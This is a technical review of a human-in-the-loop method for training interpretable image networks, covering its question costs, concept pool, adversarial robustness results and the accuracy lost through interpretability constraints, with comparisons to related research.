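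The user answers the most questions when they accept exactly one unit per round. The maximum is 10 × 11/2 = 55 questions for the ten-unit layer and 20 × 21/2 = 210 for the twenty-unit layer. The whole MNIST network therefore needs at most 265 questions, compared with 30 if the user accepts every unit the first time they see it.

A realistic total is probably nearer the lower end. If the user accepts half of the remaining units each time, rounding up, the first layer takes 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 questions and the second takes 20 + 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 38, for a total of 56. The user would also have to wait for nine training runs, or thirty in the worst case.

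Each question also involves several images. If the computer shows twenty per unit, which is only a guess, the user looks at 5,300 feature maps over 265 questions. In the worst case, the user sees the last unit in a twenty-unit layer twenty times, and so has twenty chances to accept a doubtful unit by mistake.

Lage and Doshi-Velez limit the number of questions by allowing a fixed number of proposals per concept, ten in their main experiments. The computer finds the 5% of codes that would improve predictions most, then proposes the one the user is most likely to accept, based on earlier answers about similar codes. Pan and Zhang's loop shows the user every unaccepted unit in every round, including units that the network hardly uses. Skipping those units would save time but would require a rule for removing them.

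### The concept pool

Pan and Zhang also reduce the number of questions by reusing answers from earlier networks. Colours, lines and textures appear in almost all image datasets, so a user who has accepted a horizontal-line detector in one network shouldn't need to approve the same detector in the next. The stored concepts form a *concept pool*.

The computer trains a separate small model, the concept detector, to reproduce the accepted unit's output, so that it doesn't have to store the whole old network for one unit. Training minimizes the average distance between the detector's output and the unit's output across the images in the old dataset. The computer then adds the detector to the pool.

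When the computer trains a network on a new dataset, it first compares each unaccepted unit with the stored detectors. It accepts a unit automatically if the distance between the unit and a detector is below δ on more than a share *u* of the new images. For example, with δ = 0.1 and *u* = 0.95, a unit that stays within 0.1 of the horizontal-line detector on 970 of 1,000 images passes, because 0.97 is above 0.95. The user only sees the units that match no detector. The printed version of this test needs a small repair because it checks "the" unit without going through the units one by one.

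Pan and Zhang don't give the values of δ and *u* they used, and choosing them is difficult. The units' outputs also have no fixed scale, so a new unit that detects horizontal lines perfectly but responds twice as strongly as the old one will fail unless somebody first puts both outputs on a common scale.

False matches are more worrying. Suppose a pattern occurs in only 4% of the new images. A good detector outputs roughly zero on the other 96%, and so does a dead unit. The two therefore agree on 96% of the images, and with *u* = 0.95 the computer would accept the dead unit as a detector of a pattern it never responds to. To prevent this, *u* must be higher than the share of images without the pattern, or the test must separately weight the images that contain it. The sparsity penalty makes the problem worse because it encourages outputs near zero.

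Pan and Zhang reused the stored patterns from the coloured digits for MNIST, but the two networks aren't directly compatible. The coloured-digit network moves its windows two pixels at a time, so without padding at the edges its feature maps are 6 by 6 cells, half the width and height of the first-layer MNIST maps. Its images also have three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, while MNIST images have one. Someone must resize the maps and convert the images before the computer can calculate any distance. Pan and Zhang don't describe how they did this, or how many MNIST units the pool accepted, so readers can't judge how much work the reuse saved.

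The pool is useful only if a new network learns features that resemble the old ones, and some recent evidence suggests that a sparsity penalty helps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points. After excluding the one direction that dominated the comparison, the average similarity between matched features on GPT-2 was 0.165 without a penalty on the size of the features' outputs and 0.831 with the penalty at its strongest setting. On another language model, Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 0.114 to 0.910. These autoencoders all described the same kind of data, but the concept pool has to work across datasets, which is harder.

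### An older way of adding and freezing units

Freezing units one after another is much older than Pan and Zhang's preprint. Fahlman and Lebiere (1991) used it in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* to make training faster. They had noticed that the units in an ordinary network all change at once, so the problem each unit is learning to solve keeps changing. Often many units adapt to the same part of the task and too few adapt to the rest, which they called the herd effect.

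Their method starts with no hidden units at all. The computer trains direct connections from the inputs to the outputs until the error stops falling. It then creates a candidate unit, which receives all the inputs and the outputs of any earlier hidden units but isn't yet connected to the network's output. The computer trains the candidate's incoming weights to maximise

S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚₒ − Ēₒ) |,

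where Vₚ is the candidate's value on training example *p*, Eₚₒ is the error that remains at output *o* on that example, and the bars mark averages over all examples. S is large when the candidate's value follows the remaining error. If the network keeps mistaking 4s with short crossbars for 9s, for instance, a candidate can score well by responding to exactly those images. The computer then freezes the candidate's incoming weights, connects it to the outputs and retrains all the output weights. It repeats the process until the error is low enough.

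All 100 runs succeeded on a standard test with 194 points on two interlocking spirals, taking an average of 1,700 passes through the data and using about 15 hidden units. The best earlier methods had needed 8,000 passes with Fahlman's faster training rule and 20,000 with the standard one. So freezing units doesn't have to make learning slower or less successful, at least on small problems. Pan and Zhang's loop, though, uses freezing to preserve a person's verdict, and much of the time is spent waiting for that person.

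Pan and Zhang penalise a new unit's correlation with accepted units, while Fahlman and Lebiere reward its correlation with the remaining error. This reward also discourages copies of existing units, because those units have already removed most of the error they can explain. If the outputs are weighted sums and the computer has minimised the squared error, the remaining error has no correlation with any existing unit, so an exact copy scores zero.

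Fahlman and Lebiere didn't ask whether the units made sense to people, and some of what they describe would trouble Pan and Zhang's user. They point out that one unit can serve two purposes by following the error at one output and opposing it at another, which is efficient but seems likely to produce polysemantic units. In one run on the spirals, they found that the first six units followed the curves smoothly, while the later ones responded to whatever pieces of error were left. If the same happens in Pan and Zhang's loop, the features left for the final rounds will be the hardest to name, and a unit's usefulness will depend increasingly on what the accepted units have missed.

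In the older method, Fahlman and Lebiere usually trained four to eight candidates at a time and installed the one with the highest score. They found that several candidates in each group were almost equally good, so a person could choose the most meaningful of these without making the network much less accurate. Rejected candidates would never join the network, so nobody would have to decide what to do with them. The main disadvantage is that the computer would have to finish one unit before starting the next, whereas Pan and Zhang's user can accept a whole layer in a single round.

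Recent results suggest some caution about when such a network should stop growing. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (Temel, 2026) compared new units with random weights to new units that the computer had first fitted to the remaining error, as in cascade-correlation. Fitting them first gave smaller networks. On a dataset of flower measurements, the average fell from 17.2 hidden units to 6.9, with no significant change in accuracy. On a set of 1,797 small digit images, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, but accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 92.8%. Temel thinks this is probably because the network stopped growing too early, when a few more units would still have helped.

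Unlike that stopping rule, Pan and Zhang's depends only on the user and not on the error. A layer can be finished because the user recognised nothing new in the last set of feature maps, even if the network still makes many mistakes.

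## What do the trained networks look like, and how did they perform?

Pan and Zhang ran the loop on two sets of digit images. One set was artificial, with patterns simple enough for them to list in advance what a good network should find.

### Coloured digits

The artificial dataset contains the digits 1, 4 and 7 in red, green and blue. Each combination of colour and digit is a separate class, so the network chooses among nine answers, such as "blue 1" or "red 7". Pan and Zhang assumed that people would tell these classes apart by five patterns: the three colours, horizontal lines and vertical lines.

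The network has one hidden layer with five units. In the published feature maps, each unit responds to a different one of the five patterns. For a blue "1", the blue unit and the vertical-line unit both respond, and the output stage combines their responses into the answer.

As a made-up example of how a weighted sum can do this, suppose each pattern in the image adds 4 points to every class that has it. A "1" has a vertical line, a "7" has a horizontal one, and a "4" has both, so the three classes of "4" start at −2 to offset this advantage. A blue "1" then gives 8 points to "blue 1", 6 to "blue 4", 4 each to "blue 7", "red 1" and "green 1", and 2 or 0 to the rest. These scores convert to a probability of 0.84 for "blue 1", and a person could check every step by hand.

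The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The network has exactly as many units as the dataset has assumed patterns, and nobody could choose the number that way without already knowing the patterns. With twenty units, the user would probably have had to deal with leftover units. The colours are also easy to find, because the network receives each image as separate grids of red, green and blue values. If the paint is pure, a unit can detect blue just by ignoring the other two grids.

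### Ordinary digits

In the MNIST network, the first hidden layer mostly responds to strokes in different directions. For example, one unit responds to horizontal lines and another to lines tilted by 45 degrees.

Some second-layer units also respond to lines, while others respond to more complex shapes. One responds to the corner "∠", which Pan and Zhang find in 2, 4 and 5. Another responds to a rounded shape that they find in 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Since 2, 3 and 5 usually have no closed loop, this unit probably detects a bulging curve rather than a ring. But a 0 has such a curve too, and it isn't on their list. A user could easily accept the unit as "something round" without noticing that 0 is missing.

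In the published trace of a "2", the three second-layer units that matter most are the "∠" unit at the bottom left, a horizontal-line unit at the bottom and a tilted-line unit in the middle. Their positions matter because a horizontal line at the top would suggest a 5 or a 7. The output stage has a separate weight for each of the 16 cells in a unit's feature map, so the same unit can count towards "2" in one place and against it in another.

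The trace includes only the units that contribute most. The full score for "2" is a sum of 320 products and a constant, and Pan and Zhang don't report how much of it the displayed units account for.

### Did the user judge every component?

The user judged the thirty hidden units of the MNIST network but not its output stage, which contains 38% of the network's 8,490 adjustable numbers. In the coloured-digit network, the output stage contains 1,629 numbers, or 81% of the total, and the five units contain the other 380.

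Pan and Zhang nevertheless write that each component of the decision process matches a concept people understand. This is defensible if a component is a result the network computes, as they define it. A weight would then be a relation between components, such as "a horizontal line at the bottom is evidence for a 2". But such a relation can be wrong even when the user understands both components. The output stage could treat a line at the bottom as evidence for a 7, and users would never be asked to review that relation in the loop.

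Asking people about the weights in the final sum wouldn't take much work. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) describes a digit network that stores small readable shapes and ends in a similar weighted sum. For each digit, Satkiewicz overlaid the shapes that count in its favour, with each shape's strength set by its weight. The resulting pictures look like the ten digits. A user of the loop could judge ten similar pictures at the end, which would at least cover the weights that favour each answer.

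There is also little evidence about the thirty units themselves. Pan and Zhang published only some of the feature maps, reported no acceptance counts or second opinions, and didn't have anyone rate the units of the comparison networks. So readers can't tell whether the loop produced more meaningful units than ordinary training would have, and later work suggests that ordinary training often produces meaningful units anyway.

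### Accuracy with and without an attack

Pan and Zhang compared three networks of the same shape on each dataset. They trained one normally, one with the sparsity penalty but no user, and one with the full method. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images, was 0.984 for all three MNIST networks. On the coloured digits it was 0.985, 0.985 and 0.986. Because these digits are so easy to classify, the results are little guide to how much the constraint would reduce accuracy on a harder task.

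The networks differ more when someone alters the images to cause mistakes. Pan and Zhang used two kinds of attack, and in both the attacker can see all the network's weights.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For each pixel, the computer calculates whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, moves the pixel one small step in that direction, and repeats. No pixel may end up further than ε (epsilon) from its original value. With ε = 0.2 and steps of 0.05, a pixel that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.7 in four steps, but no higher. People can still read a digit after changes of this size.

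Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (C&W) targets the scores of the possible answers instead of the usual loss. It looks for the smallest change to an image that raises a wrong answer's score above the right one's. Pan and Zhang used this type of attack at several strengths. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

| Attack | Images | Network | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
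|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Coloured | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.020 | – |
| PGD | Coloured | Sparse | 0.985 | 0.190 | 0.035 | 0.025 | – |
| PGD | Coloured | Full method | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.037 | 0.022 | – |
| PGD | MNIST | Ordinary | 0.984 | 0.712 | 0.265 | 0.037 | – |
| PGD | MNIST | Sparse | 0.984 | 0.777 | 0.355 | 0.051 | – |
| PGD | MNIST | Full method | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.392 | 0.061 | – |
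| C&W | Coloured | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.746 | 0.534 | 0.357 | 0.254 |
| C&W | Coloured | Sparse | 0.985 | 0.867 | 0.705 | 0.516 | 0.384 |
| C&W | Coloured | Full method | 0.986 | 0.882 | 0.740 | 0.579 | 0.469 |
| C&W | MNIST | Ordinary | 0.984 | 0.880 | 0.658 | 0.396 | 0.192 |
| C&W | MNIST | Sparse | 0.984 | 0.910 | 0.765 | 0.481 | 0.234 |
| C&W | MNIST | Full method | 0.984 | 0.911 | 0.785 | 0.503 | 0.274 |

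The full method scores best in nearly every comparison, but under the stronger PGD attacks, all the networks fail almost completely. At ε = 0.3, the full method gets 6.1% of the MNIST digits right, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. The coloured-digit network, whose five units all have obvious meanings, already drops to 3.7% at ε = 0.2.

### How much of the gain comes from sparsity?

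On MNIST under the PGD attack at ε = 0.2, accuracy is 0.265 for the ordinary network, 0.355 for the sparse one and 0.392 for the full method. The sparsity penalty, which needs no user, therefore accounts for 0.090 of the total gain of 0.127, or about 70%. Under the C&W attack at the same strength, it accounts for 84% of the gain.

The coloured digits at ε = 0.1 are the main exception. Under PGD, sparsity raises accuracy from 0.088 to 0.190, and the full method raises it to 0.321, so more than half of the gain comes from something other than sparsity. The full method's advantage over the sparse network disappears under stronger attacks, and at ε = 0.3 the sparse network is slightly ahead.

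Pan and Zhang attribute the rest of the gain to interpretability, because their network beats the one trained with only the sparsity penalty. But unlike sparse training, the full method also freezes units as it goes, trains the layers in order, repeats the training for several rounds and penalises correlation with accepted units. Any of these could affect how a network responds to an attack. The order of layers can't explain the gain on the coloured digits, since that network has only one hidden layer, but the correlation penalty might. If two of the sparse network's five units were nearly identical, it would have only four different detectors for five patterns.

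### The missing control

Running the same loop with units accepted at random would test whether the user's judgement matters. A real user would first go through the loop while the computer recorded how many units they accepted in each round. The computer would then start again from the same initial weights and accept the same number of randomly chosen units in each round. Both networks would have the same freezing, layer order and penalties, so only the user's judgement would differ.

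If the randomly accepted network also scored about 0.39 under PGD at ε = 0.2, the user's judgement would have added nothing to robustness. If it scored about 0.355, like the sparse network, that judgement would probably explain the remaining gain. Freezing only the units that the user rejected would give an even clearer comparison.

Both controls would need several training runs. Pan and Zhang give one figure per network and don't report how much it varies between runs. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a gap of 0.037 is too large to be due to chance in which images were chosen. But different random starting weights could easily shift accuracy by a few hundredths. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.03, ten runs of each version would give a standard error of about 0.013 for the difference between their averages, which is small enough to detect a real gap of 0.037. Random acceptance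 takes no human time, and networks this small train quickly.

### Would the gain survive a stronger attack?

An attack can show that a network is fragile but not that it is robust, because a failed attack may just be bad at finding the right change.

The C&W attack seems to have been a weak test. At ε = 0.2, the network trained with the full method classifies 74% of the coloured digits correctly under C&W but only 3.7% under PGD. If ε limits the change in the same way for both attacks, PGD found successful changes for hundreds of images on which C&W failed. The table's C&W rows therefore overstate how robust the networks are. The PGD rows might too, because PGD's success depends on settings, such as the number and size of the steps, that Pan and Zhang don't report. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,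 took 50 steps, each a quarter of ε, and repeated every attack from five starting points.

Sparse networks need particularly careful testing. PGD computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. If rectification has set a unit's output to zero, a small change usually leaves it at zero, so the attack gets no gradient through that unit. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a network with fewer active features should look more robust for this reason. This is an example of gradient masking, where the network is still vulnerable but the gradients don't lead the attack to the weakness.

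One defence deliberately relied on this effect by keeping only the few largest outputs in every layer and setting the rest to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that the defence's inventors meant to destroy the information that attacks like PGD use. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) recounts that other researchers then showed the defence was vulnerable by using 400 steps of PGD and an averaging technique to estimate the missing information. The sparsity penalty is much milder and isn't meant to hide anything, but part of its benefit could still come from masking.

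Researchers now usually start with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two improved versions of PGD, a third attack that searches for the nearest wrong answer, and Square Attack. Square Attack changes square patches at random, needs no information about slopes, and is useful against masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable scored much lower when AutoAttack appeared.

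Even AutoAttack can overestimate a network's robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that tests often use unverified code and unequal amounts of computing. They built a benchmark that ranks the attacks. A good test would combine AutoAttack with an attack designed for the specific network, but nobody appears to have done this for networks trained with the loop.

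The full method gets only 6.1% right at ε = 0.3, and better testing probably wouldn't make it look good. In 2024, Satkiewicz cited methods that could prove a network's answers correct for about 94% of MNIST test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.3. But those methods train specifically for robustness, which the loop was supposed to provide as a by-product.

### Do human-like features resist attack?

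Pan and Zhang accept that too little data or a poor training method can make a model easy to fool, but they also blame the difference between how models and people recognise digits. Slight changes to some pixels can hardly alter the direction or position of a stroke, so a model that relied on strokes, as people do, should be harder to fool.

The weak point is the inference that a unit that responds to horizontal lines responds to the same things as a person who sees them. Suppose, for example, that a unit adds up the green values in a 5-by-5 window. A bright green stroke, one pixel wide, gives 5 × 1 = 5, but a faint green haze of 0.2 over the whole window also gives 25 × 0.2 = 5. On ordinary images the unit detects green strokes perfectly, and any user would accept it. But an attacker with ε = 0.2 can make it respond at full strength to a blue "1", while a person still sees a blue digit on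 a slightly tinted background. This may partly explain why the coloured-digit network fails so badly.

Satkiewicz's experiments are the closest real test. The main network distinguishes 3s from 5s and has only about 5,000 adjustable numbers. Its central layer compares the image with eight stored shapes, each in 32 slightly shifted, rotated or stretched versions. The shapes are easy to recognise as parts of the two digits. But when Satkiewicz applied this layer directly to the image, attacks easily fooled it.

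The network became robust because of an earlier layer that treats pixel values below about 0.365 as blank and values above about 0.556 as ink, so it would completely remove a haze of 0.2. Adding this layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. Another layer, which checks whether a pixel lies on a bright line, added about 6 points, and random noise in the training images added about 62. Under AutoAttack at ε = 0.3, the complete network was about 92% accurate, and a version with about 20,000 parameters was about 80% accurate on all ten digits.

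Readability did help in one way, because Satkiewicz could see from the mismatched shapes why the network failed and design a fix. The readable shapes provided no protection without that work.

The best evidence for the argument comes from music. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) trained networks to predict eight emotional ratings of film music, such as tension and tenderness. One was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicted seven properties that musicians had rated, including melodiousness and dissonance. Another had the same layers but was not trained on the seven properties. Over ten training runs, attacks increased the concept model's errors much less than the other network's. The concept model was about as robust as networks trained on attacked examples.

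This control is better than Pan and Zhang's because it rules out a difference in architecture, but it doesn't rule out a difference in data. The concept model was also trained on ratings of 5,000 music clips, while the control was trained only on the 360 film excerpts. The equivalent of accepting units at random would be to train a third network on the same 5,000 clips with seven meaningless labels, which would show whether the meaning of the concepts matters.

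Other favourable results concern milder disturbances. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) found that features with a single meaning made models more robust to random noise, wrong labels and unfamiliar kinds of data. None of these tests searches for the worst possible change, as PGD does, so a network could handle them all and still fail under PGD.

Named concepts also don't guarantee safety. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied a concept bottleneck model that recognises 15 bird species from 312 attributes, such as the shape of the beak. Moving the list of attribute values by an average straight-line distance of only 0.46 was enough to change the model's answer. We can't infer from that distance how much an attacker would have to change the photograph.

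Sridhar's proposed defence is harder to believe. It supposedly raises the change needed to alter an answer to more than 4,200 while lowering accuracy by only 2.2%. But each of the 312 attributes runs from 0 to 1, so no two lists can be further apart than the square root of 312, or about 17.7. If changing an answer required a distance of 4,200, the model would have to give the same answer for every bird.

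In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked a different kind of readable model, the prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored example patches and adding up the similarities. They replaced the patches in a bird classifier with pieces of car photographs, and it still recognised birds with 85% accuracy. This shows that the part of a network people look at can be nonsense even when the network classifies accurately. The attack requires control over the model itself, so it isn't the threat that Pan and Zhang tested.

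Pan and Zhang also cite evidence that robust models learn features closer to human perception. Even if training against attacks tends to produce meaningful features, though, choosing meaningful features may not protect against attacks. The link may also be limited to vision. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that training on attacked examples often makes image features easier to interpret, but that other kinds of data don't show the same match with patterns people perceive.

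### Attacks on features that share units

Superposition gives a more specific reason to expect interpretable networks to be robust. If a network packs many patterns into few units, each pattern slightly disturbs the others. Suppose 50 unrelated patterns each overlap with "crossbar" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each one by 0.2 moves the network's reading of "crossbar" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as much as a real crossbar might. If every pattern had its own unit, the overlaps would be zero and this attack would not change the reading.

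Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. The more features a network packed into those units, the easier it was to attack. Training on attacked examples reduced this packing, which is called superposition. They also found signs of less superposition in robust versions of ResNet18, a photograph classifier, but they could not change superposition directly in those networks to test its effect on robustness.

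In a toy task from Stevinson and colleagues, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. The only way to change its answer was to change the evidence enough to change the correct answer too.

PGD reduced the coloured-digit network's accuracy to 3.7%, even though that network comes about as close as a trained image classifier gets to giving every pattern its own unit. The toy task's result looks better for a loop with that aim, probably because the inputs differ. In the toy task, each number already means something, while a single pixel isn't evidence for "blue 1" in particular. An attacker can therefore fool a unit by changing many pixels slightly, as with the green haze, even if the unit represents only one pattern. Stevinson and colleagues conclude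 that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

Robust networks don't always have less superposition, either, so the number of features that share a layer is an unreliable sign of robustness. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on attacked images and estimated how many features each one used. The training as much as doubled that number on two-class tasks, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. One-layer networks with 8 channels lost features, while those with 64 channels gained them even on ten-class tasks.

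Which features a network drops may matter more than how many it keeps. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At every setting tested, training on attacked examples made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which are the easiest for an attacker to erase or imitate. The sparsity penalty in the loop also pushes weak responses to zero, so some of its benefit may be real robustness after all. However, the toy networks only reconstruct their inputs, and Elimadi leaves open whether the same process makes real models easier to interpret.

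### Showing the user altered images

The loop could test a unit's robustness before freezing it. After the user accepts a horizontal-line detector, the computer could change each pixel in the sample images by up to 0.1 to make the detector respond as strongly as possible. The user would then look at the altered images and their feature maps. If the detector responds strongly where the user sees no line, it doesn't detect lines the way a person does, and the user could withdraw approval.

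This would apply what *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) calls the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: a model is robust if the changes that fool it usually look meaningful to people. The user would have to look at about twice as many maps for each accepted unit. They might also reject almost everything, since ordinary training does little to make units pass such a test. The computer would then have to train on altered images as well, which would make it hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the user.

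## How much accuracy is lost when a model may use only features a person accepts?

Every rejected feature rules out some of the networks that training could otherwise produce. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies the effect of such a restriction without defining interpretability. It compares the set of all models a learner could choose with the subset that people find acceptable. The best acceptable model can't fit the training data better than the best model overall, because it belongs to the larger set too. But if many models fit the data about equally well, some of them may be acceptable, in which case little or no accuracy is lost.

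A restriction can even improve accuracy on new data. Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error on such data into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the allowed set. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model because the learner sees only a sample of the data. A smaller set gives the learner fewer chances to pick a model that fits the sample by luck. The table shows this with made-up numbers.

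| Set of models | Error of the best model | Extra error, small sample | Total | Extra error, 100 times the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 4% | 6% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Acceptable only | 3% | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 3.2% |

The restriction lowers the total error by one point with the small sample but raises it by 0.8 points with a hundred times the data. The extra error in the table shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), as the standard upper bound does. Here m is the number of examples and C is the set's capacity, a measure of how many different labellings its models can produce.

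A smaller set of models doesn't always have the smaller estimation error. If a set contains a nearly perfect model, the bound can improve from √(C/m) to C/m, where C is the set's capacity and m is the number of examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples. The full set has a capacity of 100 and contains a nearly perfect model, while the acceptable set has a capacity of 25 and doesn't. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for the full set and √(25/10,000) = 0.05 for the acceptable set.

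A good acceptable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". No efficient method can always find a rule of this form that fits the data, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe is false. A computer can efficiently learn an equivalent rule that joins many small conditions with "and", but this rule is longer and people would find it much harder to read.

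Pan and Zhang's loop may also lose accuracy because it never searches the whole acceptable set. An accepted unit stays frozen, even if a slightly different one would have worked better with the units added later. The theory also assumes that people's verdicts don't depend on the training examples. That assumption fails if the user judges feature maps of training images, a case Dziugaite and colleagues leave as an open problem. Showing the user a separate set of images would help.

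### Why equal accuracy on digits says little

Pan and Zhang's three MNIST networks each misread about 160 of the 10,000 test digits. The theory predicts equal accuracy on an easy task like this one, because a few dozen stroke detectors are enough to read most digits, many different sets of detectors work, and people readily recognise strokes.

All three networks also had thirty hidden units, so the comparison doesn't measure the accuracy lost by choosing a network small enough for a person to review. Larger networks misread fewer than 50 of the same digits, so that choice alone may have tripled the number of mistakes. Equal accuracy would be even less surprising if the rejected units stayed in the network, as the printed algorithm implies.

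A harder task would be more informative, especially one that requires distinctions people have no words for. Researchers have tested related methods on such tasks, but not the loop itself.

### Keeping only the attributes people can name

The closest early experiment is in Parikh and Grauman's *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (2011). Their classifier recognises a scene or an animal from yes-or-no attributes such as "spotted" or "green", and may use an attribute only if people can name it.

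The computer describes each image with a list of numbers that summarise either its colours or its layout (a description called Gist). An attribute is a dividing line through the space of these numbers, with spotted animals on one side, for example, and plain ones on the other. The system builds its list of attributes as follows:

1. The computer classifies the training images using the attributes accepted so far, and finds a group of classes that it often confuses.
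2. It draws a line that splits this group in two with as wide a gap as possible.
3. It estimates whether a person could name the difference, by comparing the line with those that people have already named. If a name seems unlikely, it discards the line without asking anyone.
4. Otherwise, it shows a person a collage of 45 images, ordered from far on one side of the line to far on the other. The images are as typical as possible in all other respects, so that only the proposed attribute changes.
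5. If the person names the attribute, the computer adds it and retrains the classifier. If not, it proposes another line.

One dataset had eight kinds of outdoor scene, such as coasts, highways and forests, and the other had eight kinds of animal. Eight classes can form 247 groups of two or more, and each group gives one possible attribute. Parikh and Grauman therefore collected verdicts on every attribute in advance and replayed them to simulate a live user. They showed each collage to 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers named the property that changed across the collage and rated how obvious it was, from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). The simulated user accepted an attribute as nameable if the 20 workers' average rating was above 3.

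The panel didn't need to agree on a name. For the 50 most obvious attributes, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about 6 for the 50 subtlest. One animal attribute that the panel couldn't name separated elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep from gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas. It distinguished the animals well, but the classifier couldn't use it.

Parikh and Grauman compared their system with three alternatives:

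- One version always proposed the most useful line, without predicting whether people could name it. For the same number of proposals, it ended up with fewer named attributes and lower accuracy than the full system.
- Another used attributes that experts had listed in advance. It did worse on the animals, and on the scenes when the computer used colour. On the scenes described by Gist, the experts' list did better, because Gist was designed to capture exactly the properties on that list.
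- The last version used every proposed line, whether or not people could name it. Parikh and Grauman call its accuracy the upper bound, and describe the shortfall of their own system as the price of attributes that people can understand.

These accuracies were published only as curves, so the exact loss is unknown. The curves also don't isolate the effect of having to name the attributes. After 25 proposals, the unrestricted version has 25 attributes and the restricted one has fewer than 20, so part of the shortfall comes from having fewer attributes. More proposals might narrow the gap. Even the unrestricted version misclassified most images of the animals described by colour, since the chart's accuracy scale ends at about 35%.

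*Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*, a follow-up by Duan, Parikh and colleagues, applied the idea to parts of images, such as a white belly or orange stripes on a wing. They used photographs of birds and butterflies and asked ten people about each candidate. Their charts compare the methods at equal numbers of attributes, so differences in list length don't affect the comparison. They too treat the unrestricted version's lead as the accuracy lost by requiring meaningful attributes. On the ten hardest bird species, all the methods scored roughly between 12% and 22%, where guessing gives 10%. Classifiers this weak have little accuracy to lose, so these figures are a poor guide to modern networks.

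### Accepting one word or code at a time

Lage and Doshi-Velez report exact figures. In their method, a user builds each concept by accepting or rejecting words or medical codes. For restaurants, a concept is "on" if at least one of its accepted words appears in the restaurant's reviews. The model predicts from a weighted sum of the concepts.

The computer looks for proposals that would improve predictions and that the user is likely to accept, taking about two seconds for each. It treats two codes as similar if they tend to occur in the same records. If 50 patients have at least one of two codes and 30 have both, their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. Most versions that combined usefulness with likely acceptance predicted better than versions that used only one.

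One task was to tell well-rated restaurants from badly rated ones on Yelp, using three concepts: mentions of service, pleasant ambiance and pleasant food texture. The other task used four concepts, including anxiety and addiction, to predict whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. Both datasets had equal numbers of the two outcomes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

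Lage wrote the full lists of words and codes that the simulated users would accept, and a psychiatrist advised on the lists for the medical data. In the table, concept accuracy is how often a model's concepts were right according to these lists.

| Method | Yelp accuracy | Yelp concept accuracy | Psychiatric accuracy | Psychiatric concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting words or codes | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
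| Labelling whole examples | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model with user feedback | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse weighted sum of raw words or codes | 0.696 | – | 0.588 | – |
| Neural network | 0.909 | – | 0.635 | – |
| Random forest | 0.935 | – | 0.670 | – |

On Yelp, the accepted concepts gave an accuracy 0.129 below the neural network's and 0.155 below that of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the psychiatric data, the gaps were 0.029 and 0.064, but they look small partly because none of the models predicted the prescriptions well. The concepts kept 68% of the neural network's improvement over guessing on Yelp and 79% on the psychiatric data.

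The neural network had only as many hidden units as there were concepts, three on Yelp, so the number of features doesn't explain the gap. But the network could give any weight to each of the 1,228 words, and its units could take any value between 0 and 1. Three yes-or-no concepts have only eight combinations, so the concept model can make at most eight different predictions. Much of the loss may therefore come from the form of the concepts and the choice of these three, rather than from the user's rejections.

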